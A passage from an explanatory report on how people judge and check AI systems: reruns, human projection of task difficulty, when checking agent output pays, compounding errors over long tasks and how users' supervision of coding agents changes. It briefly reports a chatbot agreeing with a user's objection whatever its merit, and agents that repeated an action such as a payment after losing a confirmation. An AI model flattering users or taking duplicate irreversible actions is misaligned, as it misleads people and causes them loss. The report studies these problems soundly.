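Several research tools rerun the prompt for the user. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) describes one that splits a long answer into claims and shows which other samples support or contradict each claim. A user could see from such a display that ten drafts of a trip report agree on the dates and the hotel but give three different prices for the flight.

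Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. The researchers often looked at five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, but found outputs hard to compare in a long block of text. One had recruited her husband and a student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. Reif and colleagues built a tool that merges many outputs into one graph, with shared wording as a common path and differences as branches. They compared it with a plain list in three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants. Participants were more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied. They did better with the list when they had to find specific differences or understand a single set. Most wanted both.

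Repetition in these displays still reflects the model's tendencies as well as the facts. When Reif and colleagues asked for short biographies of an invented historical figure, most of the characters were named Elara, though any name would have been equally correct. A claim that appears in all ten samples may also come from such a tendency, and if it is wrong, marking it as consistent could make the error more persuasive.

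### Rewordings and "Are you sure?"

People who doubt an answer may run the same prompt again, reword it, or challenge the system in the same chat, and these test different things.

| What the user does | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same prompt in a new chat | The answer varies by chance | The system is consistent on this prompt, though perhaps consistently wrong |
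| Rewords the prompt in a new chat | The wording or chance changed it | The answer may not depend on that wording |
| Asks "Are you sure?" in the same chat | The system found an error, or followed the user's doubt | The system checked its answer, or merely repeated it |

An answer can be stable over reruns and still change when the user presents the question differently. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) calls the first kind of stability consistency over samples and stability across presentations consistency over inputs. In one of Ding's tests, GPT-4.1 mini answered 48 of the science questions with the four options in different orders, 50 times for each order. Its most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. When a user tries two wordings, a single changed answer may still be due to chance, as with the users' conflicting rules for writing prompts,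 so each wording needs several runs.

People often check an answer by asking "Are you sure?" In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that in real chatbot conversations, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to checkable answers. They class "Are you sure?" as a request for confirmation, and point out that such requests go to the same system that made the claim.

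When a user questions a model's answer in the same conversation, the reply is not a fresh sample, because it depends on the earlier answer and the user's doubt. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem with checking a model's answer at several points in one line of reasoning. Those answers tend to be wrong together because they share most of the reasoning that came before them.

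A changed answer is just as hard to interpret. In one student chat log in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), ChatGPT apologised and agreed with a student that the correct answers were b and c. This shows how it responded to an objection, but the apology would read the same if the student had been wrong. It is better to follow up by asking for something the user can check, such as which receipt supports a hotel charge.

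### How many reruns to make

For a single question, three runs in separate chats are a reasonable start. With an agent, the user also has to restore the starting conditions before each run, because the previous run may have changed them, for example by filing a report.

If the three answers agree, more reruns usually add little. They would give a better estimate of how stable the answer is, since an answer that comes up in only 37% of runs has a 5% chance of appearing three times out of three. An answer would have to come up in 74% of runs to have the same chance of appearing ten times out of ten. But more reruns can't reveal a mistake that the system makes every time. If an error would be serious, the user should check a different kind of evidence, such as the source document or a separate calculation.

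If the answers conflict, the user can increase the total to five or ten runs to see whether one answer dominates. In Ding's simulation, stopping as soon as a consensus formed took an average of 20 runs instead of 50, with no more errors in the majority answer. Even a clear majority may be wrong, as in the puzzle, so the most useful step is to find where the runs differ and check that point. If Maria's two totals for Prague differ by €70, she can look for a €70 receipt that one run left out. If no answer dominates and she can't check, she should treat the question as unanswered. Choosing the version she likes best would repeat the earlier mistake of picking one success out of several tries.

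Rerunning is most useful when there are many answers and little time to check them. In the earlier example, the agent gets 16 of 100 expense reports wrong on average. Suppose Maria has it do each report twice, and two wrong versions of the same report match half of the time. The two runs will disagree on about 21 reports. If she checks only those, she will find about 12 of the 16 errors in the first run, whereas checking 21 reports at random would find three or four. The other four or so errors will be among the 79 reports on which both runs agree. If the agent made the same mistakes in every run, the runs would never disagree, and she would find no errors this way.

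## Predicting performance on tasks that were not tried

If Maria has only seen the agent file expense reports, she has to infer from those whether it could also dispute a hotel charge or forecast next year's travel budget. Everyone who uses a general-purpose AI system makes such inferences, because nobody can try it on every task first.

Performance on an untried task is difficult to predict because an AI system can be very good at one task and bad at another that looks no harder. In 2023 Ethan Mollick and his co-authors named this unevenness the "jagged frontier", and in *The Shape of AI* he says it matches poorly with human intuitions about difficulty. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) gives an example from Stanford's AI Index, in which models could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't reliably tell the time.

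### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule that people follow in these inferences the human generalization function. Suppose someone estimates the chance that a model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly. Then they see how the model answered another question, $x'$, and estimate again. The function gives the second estimate, $b(x \mid x', f)$. The effect of seeing the other answer is

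$$\Delta = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements from people online. The questions came from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and business to puzzles designed to be hard for language models. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, and the instructions did not name any particular model.

In a pilot with random pairs, most pairs didn't change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and drew mostly on those. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, the trained model identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule that used only whether the first answer was correct. This means people's generalizations are fairly regular.

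BERT's predictions suggest that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations about arithmetic. Across random pairs of questions, the predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one.

An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone sees no connection between two questions. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people didn't change their estimate after two thirds of trials, even though the next trial was the same kind of task.

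### How a better model can do worse

If people choose what to use a model for, its results depend on their expectations as well as its abilities. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly but gets all other questions wrong. The second gets all arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions right but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable calculus. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

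Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of three types. After trying the first model, they correctly conclude that it can only do arithmetic, so they give it the 100 arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. The second model does well on arithmetic and on the harder calculus, so they assume it can do all three types. They give it all 300 questions and get 200 right answers. The better model therefore has a lower success rate than the worse one, 67% compared with 100%.

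The user still gets twice as many right answers from the better model. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful, and if it does more harm, the worse model is the better choice. The paper also proves more generally that for any two models, neither perfect nor useless, where one gets right everything the other does, some way of choosing the questions makes the better one score lower.

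To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight, using BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer. They scored each model by how well those expectations matched its results, and gave mistakes more weight for users who demand more certainty. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not. For a user who demands 99% certainty, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest (0.392).

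The paper concludes that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence for this is thin. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong. The score is then close to people's average doubt about those questions, however many there are, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would on average have put the chance of a right answer to those questions at a little over 60%. The gap of 0.013 is also small for a sample of 500 question pairs, and the expectations are BERT's predictions rather than those of people who had used the models. The result does show that people's expectations, after one answer, were hardly any lower where a strong model was about to fail.

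### What a failure at an easy task suggests

People may generalize through human projection, which means judging AI by what humans find hard or easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) divides human projection into two parts.

The first part is what they call the ability model. People act as if a single number, ability ($\theta$), determined how well an agent does in a whole field, and as if every task had a known difficulty ($\delta$). The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. School tests often use this formula:

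$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong ($\theta = 3$) or weak ($\theta = 1$), and tries either an easy task ($\delta = -1$) or a hard one ($\delta = 3$).

| Result of one trial | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Chance that the agent is strong, after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at the hard task | 50% | 12% | 81% |
| Succeeds at the easy task | 98% | 88% | 53% |
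| Fails the hard task | 50% | 88% | 36% |
| Fails the easy task | 2% | 12% | 13% |

Success on a hard task and failure on an easy one are the strongest evidence of how well a person will do on other tasks. If a new colleague couldn't add up three taxi receipts, a manager would be right to keep them away from the budget forecast.

The second part is the projection itself. People don't know how difficult a task is for an AI system, so they lean on how difficult it is for a person:

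$$\text{perceived difficulty} = \lambda\,\delta_{\text{human}} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{AI}}$$

Here $\lambda$ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for relying entirely on human difficulty. The ability model does harm only if the difficulties are wrong, because a user can then draw strong conclusions from results that provide little evidence.

### Expectations about ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether questions that are harder for people are also harder for ChatGPT, using 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each question wrong. They gave each question once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT failed about one in five questions at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest, so human difficulty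 did not predict its results. With only one run per question, we can't tell how many of those failures it would have repeated.

Researchers asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered certain questions correctly, and paid them for accuracy. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people expected about 90% on the easiest questions, roughly 8 percentage points too high, and 65% on the hardest, roughly 17 points too low. Like Maria's estimate of 84% for every expense report, their estimates were accurate on average but too high in some cases and too low in others.

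A separate group of 222 people predicted the results of a randomly chosen person. As questions got harder, their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT. People may expect questions that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, but only half as much, or they may think AI is better at mathematics in general. The second explanation has some support, because the most optimistic tenth of the people who judged a person gave estimates that fell almost exactly as the estimates for ChatGPT did.

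The researchers also showed each participant one of ChatGPT's results and asked again about a different, hard question. As the ability model predicts, successes raised estimates more when the question was hard for people, and failures lowered them more when it was easy. On the fitted lines, a success on a question that 80% of people miss raised the estimate by about 11 points more than a success on one that 10% miss. For failures, the difference was only about 5 points.

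### Sixty chances to learn

Seeing more results may not lead people to drop the assumption. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a person who projects fully never settles into using AI for only some tasks. If the AI does better than people on one kind of task, the person concludes that it has more ability and must be better at the other kind too. If it does worse, they stop using it altogether and so see no further results that could change their mind.

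In one experiment, participants saw 60 problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. For each problem, they chose a person or an AI system to solve it and then learned whether their choice had succeeded. The human solvers succeeded on 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

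| Final choice | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for the easy problems, AI for the hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| People for both | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy problems, people for the hard ones | 8.9 |

For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and "typed" its answers. For the other 58, it was called a "black box", and the instructions avoided describing it in human terms. More participants chose AI for everything in the human-like group (34%) than in the black-box group (15%), and fewer made the best choice (55% against 73%).

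Some of this over-adoption may come from luck rather than projection. Someone who gave half of the easy problems to the AI and half to people would, by chance, see the AI do at least as well on them more than a quarter of the time. But luck was the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The black-box wording also made people expect less of the AI in general, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting estimates.

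With so few participants, the true effect of the presentation could be anywhere from about 4 to 35 percentage points. In an earlier, larger sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced over-adoption, but it did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants who couldn't tell which set of problems was hard for people, so they labelled the sets by school level for the second sample. Choosing AI for everything was also a small mistake in the experiment, losing 1.2 successes out of 20.

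### Mistakes that no person would make

The same researchers also studied the idea outside the laboratory, using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to one of a set of answers that people have checked. Its answers are therefore sound, but they sometimes address a different question from the one the user asked.

In one experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents saw five real exchanges with a chatbot called Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. One group saw useless answers that a person might have given, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless answers that a person would hardly give, such as a discussion of baby food brands. In the second group, estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further and trust fell 75% further. When participants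 could choose between links to Dewey and to parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the second.

In the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. That is only about 15 and 6 people, so the figures for real use are much less reliable than those for the choice of link.

Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction to strange errors as a mistake, because Dewey measures similarity in its own way and is accurate overall. But someone who has seen only five answers doesn't know that. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may well have a worse matching system than one that confuses two questions about car seats. The experiment shows convincingly that strange errors reduce trust more, but not that this is unreasonable. However, people are less likely to act by accident on a strange error than on an answer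 that almost fits the question, because the mismatch is obvious.

Projection also affects what people expect an AI system to choose when there is no right answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make decisions about risk, delayed payments, generosity and strategy, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People's predictions also followed their own preferences, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. If Maria would always take a cheap flight with a long layover, she may expect an AI travel agent to book one without being told to.

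### An experiment with no clear penalty for easy mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same pattern but didn't. They showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching charts of seven. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

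People bid less after seeing more failures, averaging 27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five. But those who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen it fail at complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study was too small to rule out an effect of realistic size. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but two extra failures changed bids by only 2 or 3 cents. The true penalty for easy mistakes could have been as large as 3 or 4 cents. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy question lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. A bid that fully reflected a change of that size would move by less than 3 cents.

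Bids are also an imprecise measure of belief. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid 27 cents for a 54% chance of winning 50 cents, and 21 cents for a 42% chance. So while the tool's visible success rate fell from 90% to 50%, the estimate implied by the bids fell by only 12 percentage points. That resembles the conservatism in earlier experiments, but participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's. On a questionnaire about how useful AI is, mistakes on easy tasks did lower ratings slightly more than mistakes on hard ones, but the difference was only just statistically significant in a test that looked for an effect in the predicted direction.

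The design offers a further explanation, which the ability model itself provides. Everyone saw the tool try the same ten diagrams. A tool that failed at the simple ones must have succeeded at the complex ones, and those successes are good evidence of ability. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak agent, suppose the agent tries both tasks and succeeds at one:

| Result of two trials | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Chance that the agent is strong |
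|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task, succeeds at the hard one | 0.9% | 1.4% | 39% |
| Succeeds at the easy task, fails the hard one | 49% | 78% | 39% |

When everyone sees the same tasks, this formula's estimate of ability depends only on the number of successes, so the answer is the same in both cases. Someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool could therefore have bid the same amount in either group. In the mathematics experiment, by contrast, each person saw a single result, with no other result to offset it, so the two studies may not conflict.

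The first row describes a far less likely pattern, and a person who notices this might give up on the ability model. Anthis and colleagues had expected such surprises to make people less sure of the tool and so less willing to pay. They now suggest that people care both whether the pattern of errors matches their expectations and how clearly they can see that pattern. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people readily rely on it because they know what it can do. The pattern was easy to spot in the diagram task because all the failures were at one end of the scale. People who spotted it could have bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, and their average bid would have hidden the difference.

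The subject may matter too, because most adults have a firm idea of which sums are easy, but few have views on which diagrams a computer should find easy. Participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis and corrected for its many comparisons, but a new sample would have to confirm it.

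### One general ability or many

The ability model applies within a field such as mathematics. People may also believe that an AI system good in one field will be good in others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they guessed their own score and that of either an AI system or another person.

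Without feedback, people expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Other participants saw the real scores after every set. They changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but by the end they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions above an equally accurate person.

They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its scores on different topics to be much more closely linked than a person's. When a weak AI did worse than they had assumed, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first guesses had been too low. If Maria reasons like this, a few bad expense reports could discourage her from using the agent for budget forecasts, and a few good ones could make her trust it with them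 too soon.

Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, since the AI's real scores varied between topics about as much as the human ones. But the AI's scores varied that much because they picked a language model for each topic separately, so that its score would match a person's. A single real model might have had more closely linked abilities, so the participants' starting assumption wasn't necessarily wrong. The experiment does show that participants were slow to give it up.

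AI models have both general and particular strengths. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude models did better on software tests, and worse on mathematics tests, than expected from their general scores. For two of the newer models, though, the mathematics score was within a point of the general one. A good general score is therefore useful evidence of how a model will perform in a new field, but it may not reflect differences that matter for a particular job.

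These participants expected abilities to be linked, while Vafa and colleagues found that most answers didn't change people's predictions about other questions. Both findings can be true because these participants saw scores for 12 questions at once, which is much stronger evidence than the one answer at a time that Vafa and colleagues showed people. Biswas and colleagues found only a little carry-over between three unrelated tasks.

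The trivia experiment also showed a limit to projection. People who thought they had done badly on a set of questions expected another person to do badly too, but barely lowered their prediction for the AI. They thought computers were good at recalling facts, which may have given them less reason to judge the AI by their own difficulties.

### Whether human difficulty predicts AI difficulty now

In 2023, ChatGPT's accuracy in school mathematics varied little with how hard the problems were for humans. That model is now out of date, so its results don't show whether it is a mistake to predict today's AI performance from human difficulty. Newer evidence is mixed, but human difficulty often helps somewhat with prediction.

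Human difficulty is most useful for comparing harder and easier versions of one kind of task. On competition mathematics, Epoch AI found that the models available when GPT-5 was new solved over 95% of problems up to level 5 on a scale of difficulty for human competitors. GPT-5 solved a little over two thirds of the problems at levels 6 and 7. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human attempts had succeeded. One open model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three people missed and 47% of those that all three solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people missed, so a user who judged it by human difficulty would have trusted it far too little.

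*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) asked people and small models to work out what deliberately confusing computer code does. The success rates of models trained to reason at length had a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with human success rates, compared with near zero for models without that training. The version of ChatGPT used in the mathematics experiment was not a reasoning model either, which might explain part of its flat results, though nobody has tested this on the same questions.

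*HUME* (2025), a study of how computers represent the meaning of texts, compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language. The correlation was 0.47 for GPT-5, but with only 19 points, the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.75.

A rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 is modest. If someone picks two tasks at random and guesses that the one people find easier is also easier for the AI, they will be right about 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

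Models still struggle with some simple tasks. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models got every addition problem right but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid. Economists who use both tasks in experiments regard the counting as less demanding for people. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies of models that mark school pupils' short answers. The models didn't reliably do worse on the questions that human markers disagreed about. Disagreement between markers isn't quite the same as difficulty, but a teacher might easily expect the AI to fail on those questions.

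Unevenness can also shrink from one model to the next. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it with a jaggedness index. They calculate how far a model's performance on each task differs from the human average, in human standard deviations, then take the standard deviation of those differences across tasks. If the index is zero, the model differs from the human average by the same amount on every task, and human intuitions about which tasks are hard would carry over well to the model.

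| Model | Competition mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above average | 1.02 below average | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above average | 0.47 above average | 0.91 |

The newer model was less uneven because it improved most where the older one was weak. Morris and colleagues use these figures only to illustrate the index, and two tasks are too few to establish that models in general are becoming more even.

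Asking a model which tasks are hard doesn't solve the problem either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models predicted which test questions students would find difficult. Larger models agreed more with each other but not with the students' actual results, and the models were poor at identifying their own limitations. Several models that agree may therefore be no better a guide to difficulty than one model.

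Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. A user who knows nothing about an AI system needs some initial assumption, and learning about every task separately would be slow. Projection does harm when the user gives that assumption too much weight. Suppose Maria guesses that the agent would win 80% of hotel disputes, because she finds them no harder than expense reports, and it then wins one out of four. If her guess counts as much as two trials, her estimate falls to 43%. If it counts as much as 20, her estimate falls only to 71%, and she will keep handing over disputes that the agent mostly loses.

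## Deciding what to delegate to an agent and how much to check

Once Maria has estimated the agent's success probability, she has to decide which reports to give it and which of those to check. Biswas and colleagues found that people delegate mainly based on how accurate they believe the AI is. But the same belief can justify different decisions, because one mistake may cost a few euros and another several thousand.

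### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

$$\text{chance of failure} \times \text{loss if missed} \times \text{chance the check finds it} > \text{cost of checking}$$

The loss is the extra cost of an error that Maria misses compared with one she catches. Suppose the loss is €1,000 for the earlier agent, which succeeds 98% of the time, and a check costs €15 in staff time. If the check catches 90% of errors, it prevents an average loss of 0.02 × €1,000 × 0.9 = €18, so it is barely worth making. If the only likely error is an expense charged to the wrong budget, which costs €50 to correct later, the same check prevents an average loss of only €0.90, and Maria should skip it.

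With these numbers, checking starts to pay at a failure rate of 1.7% for the €1,000 error and 33% for the €50 one. An uncertain estimate can go straight into the rule, because the average loss depends only on the mean of the posterior. After five successes in five runs, someone who began with no idea should put the chance of failure at 1/7, or 14%. That already settles both cases, although five runs say little about the agent. (The rule leaves out what a check teaches her about the agent, which is a reason to check a few cheap reports early on.)

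Checks also vary in depth. Suppose Maria can compare the totals for €3 and find half of the errors, or go through every receipt for €15 and find 90%. At a 2% failure rate and a €1,000 loss, the quick check prevents €10 of loss on average. The full check passes the rule on its own, but the quick check is the better choice because the full one prevents only €8 more and costs €12 more. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same condition for choosing a deeper check, which is that the extra cost must be no more than the loss times the chance of an error times the increase in the share of errors found.

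It's easy to overlook the option of checking only part of an agent's work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked financial summaries by another AI. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average over no check at error rates above 27/600, or 4.5%. At a stated rate of 5%, where the expected time for the two was nearly the same, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of trials. It used partial checks too little, though this wasted little time in that task. Nobody has run the same test on people.

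The chance that a check finds an error is the hardest number to know. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked 1,053 paid testers to approve its actions. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If Maria's check caught errors at that rate, it would prevent less than €3 of loss per report instead of €18. People may do better with their own files, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing most human approvals with an automatic check.

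A careful person can still make the wrong kind of check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced a visible failure and sometimes a silent defect. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that defective code could also pass. Maria would make a similar mistake if she confirmed that the form was complete without adding up the receipts.

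### Which tasks to hand over

Even a good check doesn't make every task worth delegating. Suppose it costs €40 to file a report by hand, and that Maria's staff make no mistakes. With the agent, she pays €15 for a full check, €40 to redo each wrong report, and €1,000 for each error that the check misses. The average costs per report, for the agent described at the start, are:

| Type of report | Success probability | By hand | Agent, checked | Agent, unchecked |
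|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card receipts only | 95% | €40 | €22 | €52 |
| Handwritten foreign receipts | 40% | €40 | €99 | €624 |
| All reports | 84% | €40 | €37 | €166 |

If Maria knows only the overall rate, she will delegate every report, check them all and save less than €3 per report. If she delegates only the card receipts, she saves more than €14. She therefore benefits most from learning which reports this agent gets wrong.

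*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the effort of checking limits the use of AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. A tool that copies fields out of documents can be worth using even if someone reviews every output, because comparing a field with its source is quick. When checking takes nearly as much work as deciding, as it does for many matters of judgement, reviewing every output leaves little work saved. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds that more thorough checking takes more effort, since the first errors are easy to spot but finding later ones may require an expert or an independent calculation.

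Two agents with nearly equal accuracy can also need different amounts of review. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

An average cost is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average. They treat safety as a separate, hard constraint, so no decline in it is acceptable. Maria could likewise require her approval for every payment to a new bank account, however good the agent's record.

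### How errors add up over a long task

A budget forecast may take an agent 50 steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the steps are independent and one mistake spoils the forecast, the chance of a correct result is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 69 steps without an error is just under half. To have a 90% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

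This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it caught and fixed nine in ten of its mistakes before they did any harm, the chance of success over 50 steps would rise from 61% to 95%. Wang and colleagues show the same effect with a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 5% chance of turning that error into permanent failure. Without recovery, about one run in ten avoids permanent failure over 100 steps, compared with about six in ten when there is a 25% chance of recovery at each step.

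Real agents may not recover that well. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs, nearly all by two systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. However, the sample excluded runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover. No human checked the AI's analysis, either. Attempts to recover can also do damage. In one test the researchers cite, agents that simply tried again after losing a confirmation repeated the action in 53% of trials, which for Maria could mean paying a claim twice.

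Dependence between steps can make the 61% too low or too high. Suppose half of the forecasts are easy, with 99.9% of steps right, and half are hard, with 98.1% right. The average step is still right 99% of the time, but the chance of getting all 50 steps right rises to about 67%, because most of the errors fall in the hard forecasts. The 61% is too high if Maria measured the 99% on short tasks and the agent makes more errors as a task goes on. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which inserting wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate.

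In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would then have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Zhao reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

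Zhao argues that the data behind that conclusion can't establish it, because they show only how success varies between short and long tasks. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with a 90% chance of success each day, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Average success is 50% over one day and 41% over two, rather than the 25% expected if every job had a 50% chance each day. The risk of failure appears to fall on the second day because most of the jobs that survive the first day are easy, even though the risk within each job is constant.

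Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. For some models, Zhao finds signs that the risk rises during a task, but this result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The apparent rise could also occur because human working time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Maria therefore shouldn't assume that the risk has passed when an agent is halfway through a forecast.

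She can be more confident that high reliability requires shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated how long a task could be, measured by the time a human needs to do it, before a model's success rate dropped to a given level. The length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, it would be only about three times shorter.

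Splitting a long job also lets her check between the parts. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. If she checks the plan and the first figures of a budget forecast, she might catch an error before the agent bases the rest of the forecast on it.

### Ten reports at once

Suppose Maria has seen five successes in five runs on randomly chosen reports, began with no idea how good the agent was, and now wants to give it ten more. The next report has a 6/7 chance of being right. The chance that the next $m$ reports are all right, after $n$ successes and no failures, is

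$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After five successes, the chance that the next ten reports are all right is 6/16, or 37.5%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 62.5%, although each report on its own will probably be right.

The chance that all ten reports are right is higher than the 21% Maria would get by multiplying 6/7 by itself ten times. That calculation assumes she knows the agent's success rate is exactly 6/7. She doesn't, and all ten reports share whatever the real rate is. A good agent is likely to get them all right and a bad one is likely to get several wrong, so very good and very bad batches are both more common than the calculation suggests. The chance of four or more failures in ten is 11.5%, compared with 4% if she knew the rate was 6/7.

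The expected loss from ten separate reports is ten times the expected loss from one, so the checking rule doesn't change. But if one error spoils the whole batch, for example because the auditors send back all ten reports, the rule should use the 62.5% chance of at least one error in the batch instead of the 14% chance of an error in a single report. To be 90% sure of a perfect batch of ten, she would need to have seen 89 successes in a row.

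Because the reports share this uncertainty, it is also useful to check a few before releasing the rest. An error in any of those should lower her estimate for every other report in the batch.

### How supervision changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they use them more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

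Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, because someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. Such a change would be a form of learning, though the data don't show that the interruptions came at the right moments. In a sample of interruptions, only about a third were made to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and another 17% were made because the agent was slow or doing too much.

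Other causes could produce the same trend. The company notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users had to approve everything by default. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group even if nobody changed their mind.

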